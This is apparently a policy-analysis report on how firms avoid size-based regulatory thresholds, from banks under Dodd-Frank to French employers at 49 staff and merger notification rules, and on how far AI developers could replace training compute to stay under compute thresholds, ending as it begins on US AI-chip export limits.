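Environmental thresholds are the closest match for compute thresholds in this group because they often decide which sites the rules cover. The US Clean Air Act classifies a plant by its potential to emit, the pollution it could release if it ran at full capacity all year. The default threshold for a "major source" is 100 tons a year, and it is lower in the most polluted areas. Major sources face tighter emission standards, more frequent permit renewals and, in polluted areas, the cost of emission reductions elsewhere.

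A company can lawfully avoid the stricter duties that apply above an emissions threshold. Williams Mullen's *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)*, a law firm's guide, describes the "synthetic minor source", a plant whose owner accepts enforceable limits that keep its potential emissions below the threshold. The owner might agree to run a boiler for only part of the year. If the boiler would otherwise have run all year, the threshold has reduced pollution. If the owner never meant to run it that much, the plant escapes the stricter duties without polluting any less. Emissions records alone would not distinguish the two cases, because nobody observes the owner's original plans.

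There is little evidence that plants shrink to stay under regulatory thresholds. Ito and Sallee cite a 2000 study in which Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found that firms chose counties with looser air-quality rules, but found no sign that firms adjusted their size to avoid regulation. Counting plants near a threshold would not capture this response in location.

The evidence is firmer for livestock farms. In 2003 the federal government tightened the Clean Water Act's manure rules for the largest operations, including those with 2,500 or more hogs. Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key found that the number of hog farms varied smoothly with size around that threshold before the change, but that there was a sharp break there by 2007. They estimate that 8 percent of the potentially regulated farms near the threshold avoided the rules by staying just below it, and that as many as 23 percent did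 so in some states. The absence of a break before 2003 is good evidence that the rule caused it, though head counts don't show whether farmers kept fewer hogs or divided their herds between two businesses.

Most farms near the size threshold did not avoid the rules, and the rules had some effect on the farms they covered. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (2025) linked records of Iowa hog farms to downstream water monitors and found that ammonia concentrations below the largest farms fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. Gabriel Lade, an economist who worked on the study, nevertheless told Ohio State University that size-based rules can have unintended consequences and that the hog-farm rules "probably deserve a rethink".

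## How banks and companies responded to size thresholds

Many financial and employment laws, like the rules for hog farms, apply only to firms above a certain size. Researchers have used these thresholds to estimate how much the laws cost the firms they cover, a figure regulators seldom know.

### American banks at $10 billion and $50 billion

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put heavier duties on larger banks. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run yearly stress tests (simulations of how it would cope with a severe downturn), appoint a risk committee with independent directors and report to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Act also capped the fees such a bank could charge shops for debit-card payments. A bank with more than $50 billion had to meet stricter capital and liquidity requirements, run more stress tests and prepare a yearly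 plan for how it would be wound up if it failed.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, examined the quarterly assets of American banks larger than $1 billion from 2001 to 2019. For every bank with between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets, there were 1.09 banks with between $10 billion and $11 billion before the financial crisis, and 0.42 after the Dodd-Frank Act. Nothing similar happened at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the drop.

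### From bunching to a cost

A bank that stays at $10 billion to avoid the rules gives up the profit it would have earned by growing. It will accept that loss only if complying would cost more. Among the banks that stay, the one that would have grown largest would do about as well by growing and complying, so its lost profit roughly equals the cost of the rules. Researchers can therefore work out that cost if they can estimate how large the bank would have become.

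In Alvero and colleagues' model, a bank must offer higher interest rates to attract more funds, so a smaller bank earns more on each dollar. Suppose that without the rules a bank would choose to be m times as large as the threshold. If it stops at the threshold, it has 1/m of the assets but earns 1 + ln m times as much on each dollar, where ln is the natural logarithm. It keeps (1 + ln m)/m of its profit. For the indifferent bank, the cost of the rules as a share of profit, τ, equals the share it would lose:

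τ = 1 − (1 + ln m)/m

Alvero and colleagues estimated from the shape of the size distribution that the bank indifferent between staying below the $10 billion threshold and growing past it would have had $10.97 billion in assets. This implies that regulation costs a bank above the threshold 0.41 percent of its annual profit, or about $650,000 a year for a $10 billion bank with the sample's average profit.

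The formula also shows what the data would look like if the rules cost more. Alvero and colleagues cite two surveys that put the Act's costs at 1.8 and 9.9 percent of profit.

| Assets the bank would choose without the rules | Profit lost by staying at $10 billion | Choice if the rules cost 0.41% | If 1.8% | If 9.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.5 billion | 0.1% | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| $11 billion | 0.4% | Cross | Stay | Stay |
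| $12 billion | 1.5% | Cross | Stay | Stay |
| $15 billion | 6.3% | Cross | Cross | Stay |
| $20 billion | 15.3% | Cross | Cross | Cross |

If the higher survey estimate were right, banks that wanted up to $17 billion in assets would have stopped at $10 billion. The estimated range of banks that did so ends near $11 billion. Part of the gap may arise because the surveys cover the whole Act, while bunching reflects only the costs that begin at the threshold. But Alvero and colleagues think that banks also inflate their estimates to win lighter rules.

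At $50 billion, the extra duties cost a bank another 0.11 percent of its profit. A bank that would otherwise have had about $52 billion in assets would do equally well by staying below the threshold or exceeding it. Including the cost of the duties that begin at the lower threshold, a $50 billion bank loses 0.52 percent of its profit, or $4.16 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers. Few banks changed their size at either threshold, because the profit a bank gives up rises steeply the further it moves from its preferred size. In Alvero and colleagues' simulation, the output of firms that depend on bank loans falls by only 0.02 percent.

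The method's main weakness is its assumption that banks stay below the threshold whenever doing so is profitable. If some banks overlooked the threshold, as many Pakistani taxpayers did, or could not shrink in time, the true cost is higher than 0.41 percent. The estimate also depends on how bank sizes would have been distributed without the Act, but two different assumptions gave similar results.

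Ordinary accounting comparisons are a worse way to measure the cost of these rules. Alvero and colleagues compared the legal, audit and staff expenses of banks above and below $10 billion in assets and found no clear increase after the Dodd-Frank Act. Such comparisons miss the cost of a stricter capital requirement, which does not appear as an expense, and they leave out of the affected group the banks that stayed below the threshold to avoid the rules.

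Before 2018, a bank just above $10 billion in assets had to meet four major requirements at once. That year Congress loosened the Act and, among other changes, freed most banks with less than $250 billion from the stress tests, though the debit-card fee cap still began at $10 billion. The estimated cost at the $10 billion threshold fell by about half, and the cost at $50 billion almost disappeared. Only six quarters of data followed the change, but this is good evidence that a threshold leads to more avoidance when it carries more duties.

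### Shrinking for one day a year

Regulators also require the world's most important banks to hold extra capital. Each year they score large banks on size, links to other banks, complexity and similar measures. The extra capital rises with the score, in steps from 1 to 3.5 percent of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are). A bank with €1 trillion of such assets needs €5 billion less capital if its requirement drops from 1.5 to 1 percent.

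Banks report the figures for their global systemically important bank (G-SIB) score as they stand at the end of the business year. In *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour* (2018), Behn, Mangiante and colleagues asked whether banks shrink temporarily for that date, a practice called window dressing. In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), the published version of their research, they found that G-SIBs reduced a range of activities at year-end and faced lower capital requirements as a result.

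Banks might cut back anyway, to look safer in their annual accounts or to reduce taxes on their balance sheets. The stronger evidence that the surcharge matters is that banks cut back further when they had more to gain from a lower score or had balance sheets that were easier to adjust. However, Naylor et al. (2024) point out that the earlier studies, including this one, covered a limited set of banks and years.

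A bank's score depends on its share of all the banks' activity, so window dressing by some banks raises the scores of the others. Suppose ten banks each hold 100 units of some activity, a 10 percent share each. If three of them cut to 80 on the reporting date, the total falls to 940. Those three banks' shares drop to 8.5 percent each, and the other seven banks' shares rise to 10.6 percent, which may be enough to raise their surcharges. As Naylor et al. note, regulators may then require extra capital from the wrong banks.

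Several Dodd-Frank duties depend on a bank's assets over several quarters. The stress tests used average assets over four quarters, and a bank escaped the consumer bureau's supervision only after four consecutive quarters below $10 billion. Alvero and colleagues got nearly the same results whether they measured banks by year-end assets, the four-quarter average or the lowest of the four quarters. This suggests that the banks avoiding the $10 billion threshold stayed small all year. Measuring over several quarters prevented banks from avoiding the rules by shrinking for a few days, but it did not stop avoidance altogether.

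An AI developer cannot temporarily reduce a model's training compute, because the total only rises. It can postpone further training, and it might shift income between calendar years to stay under a revenue threshold.

### Listed companies and disclosure rules

American securities rules often apply only when a company's public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, exceeds a set amount. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates from bunching below these thresholds that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1 percent of its market value. The published version examines three rules, the cheapest of which costs 1.2 percent. According to Columbia Business School, the researchers compared the distribution of company sizes with the distribution in the years before each rule, which guards against mistaking an older cluster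 for avoidance.

A lasting cost of 0.41 percent of profit also lowers a bank's value by about 0.41 percent, so the figure for listed companies is ten times as high. One reason is that many compliance costs are roughly fixed, and companies near a float threshold tend to be much smaller than a $10 billion bank. An annual compliance cost of $1 million equals 0.6 percent of profit for a bank that earns $160 million, but 20 percent for a company that earns $5 million.

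Another reason is that each study must assume how much firms lose by avoiding the threshold. If the banks near $10 billion had lost half as much profit by staying small, the same bunching would imply that the rules cost half as much. The main weakness of the 4.1 percent estimate is that nobody outside a company observes what it costs to reduce its float, for example by borrowing instead of issuing shares. If companies can do this more cheaply than Ewens and colleagues assume, the estimate is too high.

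The response also varied over time. A rule on audits of internal controls, which followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, applied to companies with a float of $75 million or more. Bunching at that threshold was modest and had almost disappeared by the early 2010s. Ewens and colleagues estimate that regulation explains only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies, and that it reduces the number more by discouraging private companies from listing than by pushing listed companies to leave.

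### French companies with 49 employees

French companies with 50 employees must set up a health and safety committee and a works council (an elected body that represents staff), and must share profits with employees. Far more companies report 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what the duties that apply from 50 employees cost the economy. The paper finds a bulge in the number of companies just below 50 employees and a lasting drop in the number of larger ones, as though the rules had made all of them smaller. From the lasting drop, it infers that the duties act like a 2.3 percent tax on labour for every company above the threshold.

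In their model, this causes a loss of 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages can fall freely, because lower wages would then keep more people in work. Workers lose most, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages without bearing the duties. The estimated loss thus depends heavily on an assumption about wages that cannot be checked from the bulge of firms at 49 workers.

It also depends on companies actually being smaller, rather than under-reporting their headcount. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) rebuilt each company's headcount from the payroll records that employers send to the social security system. These records are hard to falsify because they determine each worker's pension and other benefits. When they counted employees by the same definition as the tax returns, the spike in the number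 of companies with 49 employees and the drop above 49 both disappeared.

Some of the mismatch between reported headcounts and payroll data was innocent, as most companies got the number slightly wrong even when they had 30 or 40 employees. But the share that reported too few employees rose from about 50 to 70 percent around the 50-employee threshold. Companies at or just above the threshold were unusually likely to report exactly 49, so those with 50 employees left out one and those with 51 left out two. This pattern faded with distance from the threshold but was still visible more than 20 employees above it. Over-reporting showed no such pattern, which rules out random error in the payroll data as the explanation.

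Companies risked little by misreporting their headcount on tax returns, because the figure generally did not affect their tax bill and an error normally brought no fine. Yet unions and employees often could see no other figure, since the legal count used full-time equivalents over many months and required contract details that only the employer had. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent at a declared headcount of 50, but hardly changed at a payroll headcount of 50. In one dispute over profit-sharing, the two sides' auditors counted 50.31 and 49.98 employees for the same month in 2004, and France's highest civil court settled the matter only in 2017.

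Companies that declared 50 or more employees earned about €1,100 less profit per employee, or €55,000 for a company of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing. Their total includes €29,000 for a council budget that the law sets at 0.2 percent of the wage bill. At the €20 an hour they use for labour elsewhere, that budget would be only about €3,000, which reduces the explained part to about €30,000.

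Applying Garicano and colleagues' 2.3 percent to the same wage bill of about €1.6 million gives €37,000. The two studies therefore roughly agree on what the duties cost a company with 50 employees that complies, but they disagree about how many companies comply and whether the rest stay small. A company with 55 employees that declares 49 keeps producing as before, so the economy does not lose the output that Garicano and colleagues' model counts as lost. Profit-sharing also moves money from owners to workers, which does not in itself waste resources.

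The payroll evidence is more convincing about company size, but it doesn't show that the threshold had no real effect. Companies that under-reported their size had been growing much faster than those that didn't, and afterwards grew about as fast, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of the rules. The payroll count also leaves out agency workers, who count towards the legal threshold. Garicano and colleagues report that their results hold when they allow for evasion.

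In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), a policy brief on the same research, Askenazy and colleagues suggest enforcing the law with payroll data the authorities already hold. France had instead relaxed the threshold in 2019, so that some duties begin only after a company has exceeded it for five consecutive years. This spares companies that grow temporarily, but a company that drops below 50 employees once every five years could avoid those duties indefinitely.

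Developers hold the records of their training compute, and outsiders see mainly what the developers declare, as with the legal headcount of French companies. Cloud providers' invoices and usage logs could provide an independent check, as payroll records did in France, but not for a developer that owns its data centres.

### Mergers that escaped notice

American companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a merger above a certain value. In 2001 a reform raised the threshold from roughly $10 million to $50 million, and notifications fell by 70 percent. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still required notification. It also compared mergers between competitors with other mergers.

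After the reform, investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply among those deals. Among larger deals, mergers between competitors didn't rise relative to other mergers. Companies had apparently been avoiding deals that they expected the authorities to examine. This would not show up in enforcement records, because the authorities blocked very few mergers even before the reform, about 13 a year according to Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*.

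The original study left out deals with unpublished prices, about 60 percent of the total. In a follow-up, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that mergers between competitors had risen in that group too. Companies also withheld prices more often after the reform, which makes sense if they wanted to avoid attention. Wollmann inferred some of the missing prices from annual reports. If a company spent $40 million on acquisitions in a year and made only one, that deal cost $40 million. Including such mergers raised the estimate of the output affected from $273 billion to $658 billion.

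Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but argues that the study doesn't show they harmed competition. The study counts companies as competitors if they share a broad industry code, but firms with the same code may sell different things in different cities. Wollmann acknowledges that the results alone cannot show whether the exemption did more harm than good. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a later study of the reform, notes that it also abolished a separate trigger based on the percentage of shares acquired, so the dollar threshold may not account for the whole change.

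Banks well above $10 billion ignored the threshold because getting below it would have cost them too much. The merger response differed from the bunching among banks because the newly exempt mergers were already small enough to qualify, so companies could respond without changing the size of a deal. A researcher who looked only for a cluster of deals just below $50 million could have missed most of the effect. A regulator that raises a compute threshold would face the same problem, because developers might take less care with models anywhere between the old threshold and the new one.

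Wollmann's research on kidney dialysis found direct evidence of harm, which the broader study lacked. Many patients can choose only among nearby clinics, so even a cheap acquisition may remove a clinic's main rival. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that dialysis mergers exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement and lowered the quality of care. Requiring notification of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million.

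## How far developers can replace training compute with other inputs

An AI developer that stays below a compute threshold gives something up, as does a bank that stays below $10 billion in assets. How much the developer loses depends on how well other inputs can replace training compute. Better methods, more computation when the model is used, and building on an existing model can each replace some of it. Researchers have estimated how much each can replace, mostly using models older or smaller than those near today's thresholds.

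### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, which they call algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its pace by placing 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the compute of the final training run, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, each trained with a single recipe. The average was 0.168, so doubling compute adds about 0.12 to a model's capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

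That figure is very uncertain because k comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold falls, and the third implies a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the required compute halves every 8.4 months, or falls 2.7-fold a year.

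These rates determine how long a developer that cuts its compute must wait for better methods to restore the lost capability.

| Cut in training compute | Wait if methods improve 2.7-fold a year | If sixfold | If twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.3 months | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
| One third | 4.9 months | 2.7 months | 1.6 months |
| Half | 8.4 months | 4.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 90 percent | 28 months | 15 months | 9 months |

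A developer whose planned training compute is slightly above a threshold could drop below it and lose a few weeks. One that planned to use ten times the threshold would lose about a year waiting for better methods to make up the difference, and its rivals would have those methods by then too.

Some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. One is mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. In a hypothetical example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), this design might improve efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total efficiency gain for language models of roughly 3,360-fold over about a decade, or 2.3-fold a year, but perhaps only 20-fold for models trained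 with 10^16 FLOP. Most of the measured gain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Developers near a legal threshold can therefore save more compute than experiments on small models suggest, but they can't rely on a steady yearly saving.

Researchers also need compute to test ideas for better methods. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, replacing that compute takes a great deal of extra labour.

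Methods that save training compute may have improved faster in 2026. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods, so we can't tell from the loss alone how much compute the newer methods save.

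### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Many then train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. This produces a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77 percent. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1-high scored 95 percent. Epoch AI thinks the extra training for o1-high probably used less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

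Ho and colleagues rate GPT-4o at 1.77 and o1-high at 2.28 on their scale. By their formula, 10 percent more pretraining would have added about 0.016, so reinforcement learning added roughly 30 times as much. To match that gain with pretraining alone, OpenAI would have needed about 20 times as much pretraining compute, or between 13 and 70 times as much using the k of individual Llama families.

This overstates what reinforcement learning did by itself, because o1-high also uses much more computation on each answer. But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, saw a similar jump within one training run. Its R1-Zero model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 percent to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

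Later models show the same pattern. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, although the two had about the same pretraining loss. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's research, adds GPT-4.5, which scored only 137 despite a clearly lower loss than o3's. OpenAI got more capability from reinforcement learning on an ordinary base model than from a better base model without it.

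Replacing pretraining compute with reinforcement learning should save less as developers do more of it. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning compute that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute would catch up in about three and a half to seven months. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Developers will move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning until an extra operation adds the same capability in either stage, after which moving more would save nothing. Both stages also count towards the EU and state thresholds, so the shift helps a developer stay under them only if total compute falls.

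### More computation at the time of use

A model can also do better by using more compute to answer each request. It can reason for longer, or it can produce many answers from which a checking program picks the best.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects estimates of how much training compute developers can replace by using more computation per answer. Starting from a model with the usual balance of size and data, a developer that raises computation per answer 100- to 1,000-fold can usually cut training compute about 100-fold without losing performance. Beyond that the gains mostly stop, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer makes up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut in training compute. In one mathematics test, ten times as many attempts at each problem helped about as much as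 five times the training compute.

These are early estimates. Pistillo and Villalobos took the main ones from a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and David Atkinson, which predates reasoning models, and they note that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure compute savings. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes that performance stays the same if developers halve training compute and double the compute used to run the model, but it relies on the same analysis, so it does not independently support the estimates.

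Newer work suggests that the trade is often less favourable. In the theoretical model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra computation at use beats extra training when the task is easy enough and the developer has a reliable way to score answers, but the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tested a small model with 0.8 billion parameters that runs each token through some of its layers again. After 5 billion tokens of training, an ordinary model needed 18 percent more training text to match it. The repeated layers raised training compute by 16 to 25 percent, depending on how one counts, so they saved little or no training compute overall, and they added computation every time someone used the model.

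That recurring computation matters most to companies with many customers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 and makes up the difference by using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per token of output. A typical model trained with 10^26 FLOP needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP to produce a token. The smaller model needs about 2 × 10^11, which rises to between 2 × 10^13 and 2 × 10^14 with the extra computation. After 0.5 to 5.5 trillion tokens, the developer has used as much extra computation on output as it saved in training. A service with 100 million users who each receive 1,000 tokens a day produces that many tokens in 5 to 55 days.

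Using more compute to run a model in place of training compute suits a laboratory that wants a few very valuable answers, but not a popular chatbot. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that this substitution may not be economical. A popular service has an incentive to train a smaller model for longer than usual, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. A common rule of thumb for getting the most capable model from a given compute budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. The extra training pays for itself once customers have used the model enough. For such services, the commercial incentive to use more training compute works against a threshold's incentive to use less.

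### Learning from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers can also reuse an earlier model's parameters or skills instead of training from scratch. The estimates Pistillo and Villalobos collected vary widely by method.

| Method | What the developer reuses | Estimated saving in training compute | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
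| Distillation | A stronger model's outputs | 60 percent for the best students; up to about tenfold assumed | Language models |
| Kickstarting | A trained agent, as a teacher | About tenfold fewer training steps | Agents trained by reinforcement learning |
| Reincarnation | An earlier agent's learning | 10- to 15-fold to match the earlier agent, 2- to 5-fold to surpass it | Agents trained by reinforcement learning |
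| Expansion | A small model's parameters, as part of a larger one | 20 to 76 percent | Mostly small language models |

The tenfold figure for distillation is generous. It relies largely on examples in which the student is much smaller than its teacher or took much less compute, but a student trained with a tenth of the teacher's compute saves that much only if it is as capable as the teacher. The 60 percent figure for distillation is more relevant to a developer near a threshold because it compares distilled and ordinary models at the same performance. The 76 percent saving from expansion comes from an image model, and the savings for language models in the same study were smaller, at 39 and 60 percent.

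Distillation also requires a trained teacher model. A company that trains a teacher with 10^26 FLOP and then a student with 10^25 uses 1.1 × 10^26 in total, and the student is probably no better than the teacher. Distillation is worthwhile if the company wants the teacher anyway, or if somebody else trained it. According to Epoch AI, developers usually distill models because smaller ones are faster and cheaper to run. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

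Synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates, works in a similar way. Microsoft used GPT-4o to generate data for its phi-4 model. Epoch AI estimates that the generation took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute, but regards phi-4 as an extreme case.

Continuing to train an existing model on general text saves very little compute, because the developer still has to use more compute to improve the model. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that reducing a model's prediction error by 2 percent takes about 14 percent more compute. They also say that fine-tuning rarely creates new general abilities. That was a reasonable summary of the fine-tuning they reviewed, much of which used under 1 percent of the original compute, but the gains from reinforcement learning have made it outdated.

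Multiplying all these savings together would count some of them twice. In Ho and colleagues' formula, b includes everything that improves a model's scores except the compute used in its final training run, so the sixfold yearly gain already includes much of what reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better data contributed.

### Why developers use these methods anyway

Almost every method here is cheaper or better than the one it replaced, so developers would adopt it even without a threshold. Epoch AI's comparison is a good example. OpenAI had no legal reason to build o1 with only a modest amount of extra compute, because GPT-4o's successors were not near any American threshold that carried heavy legal obligations, and reinforcement learning was better value for money.

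The largest developers have also increased their training compute while making their methods more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, while efficiency has improved two- to sixfold. If developers had used better methods only to save compute, their training compute would have fallen. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, based on multiplying the gains from better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms.

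In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, doubling compute adds 0.12 to capability whatever the value of b, so a better method doesn't make extra compute less useful. If the method works best in large runs, as mixture of experts seems to, it makes extra compute more useful.

Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models gained about 0.55 a year, of which better methods alone would have supplied about 0.30. A developer that kept its compute at a threshold for a year while its rivals grew at the usual pace would fall 0.25 behind, or about five and a half months of progress. After two years it would be about eleven months behind. Few leading companies would accept that to avoid the duties in the EU or the American states, because the duties cost far less than a year's lead is worth. A company content to trail the leaders might accept it, but it would look much like one that trails for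 lack of money.

A company can use more compute every year while its individual training runs stay fairly small, because much of the compute for AI research goes into experiments, not the final training run. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic later confirmed that this includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

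Developers have commercial reasons to use these methods, but the law could still give them an extra incentive. A company whose planned training compute is 5 percent over a threshold could get under it by adopting a method slightly earlier, or using it slightly more, than it otherwise would, and the published savings are large enough to make that easy. Developers could also hide or under-report training, but that is a problem for inspectors and doesn't affect how well one input replaces another.

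### Why parameters and data are easier to change

Legislators could count parameters or training data instead of compute, and the EU's Annex XIII already lists both among the criteria for designating a model. Developers can change either number without much effect on the other things they care about. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a developer can halve the parameters, double the tokens and use about the same compute.

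Models already on the market show how far this can go. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen2-0.5B model on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times as many as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. The last column below shows the size of the model that the same compute would train under that rule.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Parameters at 20 tokens each |
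|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 77 billion |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 12 trillion | 3.6 × 10^22 | 17 billion |

A limit on parameters would reward developers for making small models and training them for longer. Such a model would be weaker than a larger one trained with the same compute, but many developers would accept that because it would be cheaper to run. Qwen2-0.5B, for example, has one thirty-fifth of the parameters that its compute could have supported.

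The number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model is ambiguous. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token. Training it takes about as much compute as training an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters on the same text. A developer could defend either number, and they differ by a factor of 20. A rule that counted all the parameters would discourage an efficient design, while a rule that counted only the active ones would encourage developers to add as many inactive ones as their memory chips can hold.

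Measuring a model's size in memory is an unreliable basis for a rule because developers can store the same parameters at lower precision. They commonly store each parameter in 16 bits and can often reduce this to 4 with little loss of quality. A model with 100 billion parameters then takes up 50 gigabytes instead of 200, although its training took the same number of operations. Counting parameters avoids this problem but treats a 4-bit parameter the same as a 16-bit one. Compute counts have a milder version of this weakness, because an operation on 8-bit numbers usually counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers but uses fewer hardware resources.

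Data is the hardest of the three to count. The number of tokens depends on how the developer's software splits up text. The same text contains 20 percent fewer tokens if they average five characters instead of four. A developer can also train on the same text twice, and a rule would have to specify whether to count it once or twice. Careful filtering can make a smaller data set as useful as a larger one. Reinforcement learning needs a set of problems and a way to score the answers, but the model generates most of the text it learns from. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, trained partly in practice environments whose tasks, tools and marking schemes were generated by other models.

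Developers can also use compute to replace data. The repeated layers in *There Is No Free Loop* and the offline training phases in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* both use more computation on each example so that the model learns more from it. The second method uses several times the training compute of the ordinary version. Useful text is getting scarce, so developers have a commercial reason to do this, and a limit on data would give them another. A model trained this way could count as small under such a limit while using more compute than before.

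Compute is harder to change because somebody has to buy or rent the chips. As Epoch AI argues, developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it means about the same thing from one company to another. Its main weakness is preparatory computation, such as that used for teacher models and reward models (which score answers during reinforcement learning), because rules differ on how much of it they count.

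## AI chips designed to fit export limits

AI developers have to buy or rent chips, and since 2022 the United States has set numerical limits on the specifications of AI chips that companies may sell to China. After each of the first two versions of the rules, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, offered Chinese customers chips just inside the limits. The rules and the chips' specifications are public, so outsiders can compare them, which they can rarely do for training runs.

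### What the rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule scored each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the length of each operation in bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. This score is now called total processing performance, or TPP. Counts of training compute usually don't adjust for operation length.

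The Bureau also measured interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. This speed matters because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips. The measure excluded traffic between a chip and its memory. A chip needed a licence for China only if it scored at least 4,800 and had an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by staying below either threshold.

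A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced interconnect speed with performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Bureau wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Nvidia's H100, for example, has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of about 815 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Four chips a quarter of its size would each have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 threshold, but their density would still be about 19.

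| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Sale to China from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| Data centre | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the Bureau |
| Data centre | 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the Bureau |
| Other, such as gaming | 4,800 or more | Any | Advance notice to the Bureau |

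### The A800 and H800

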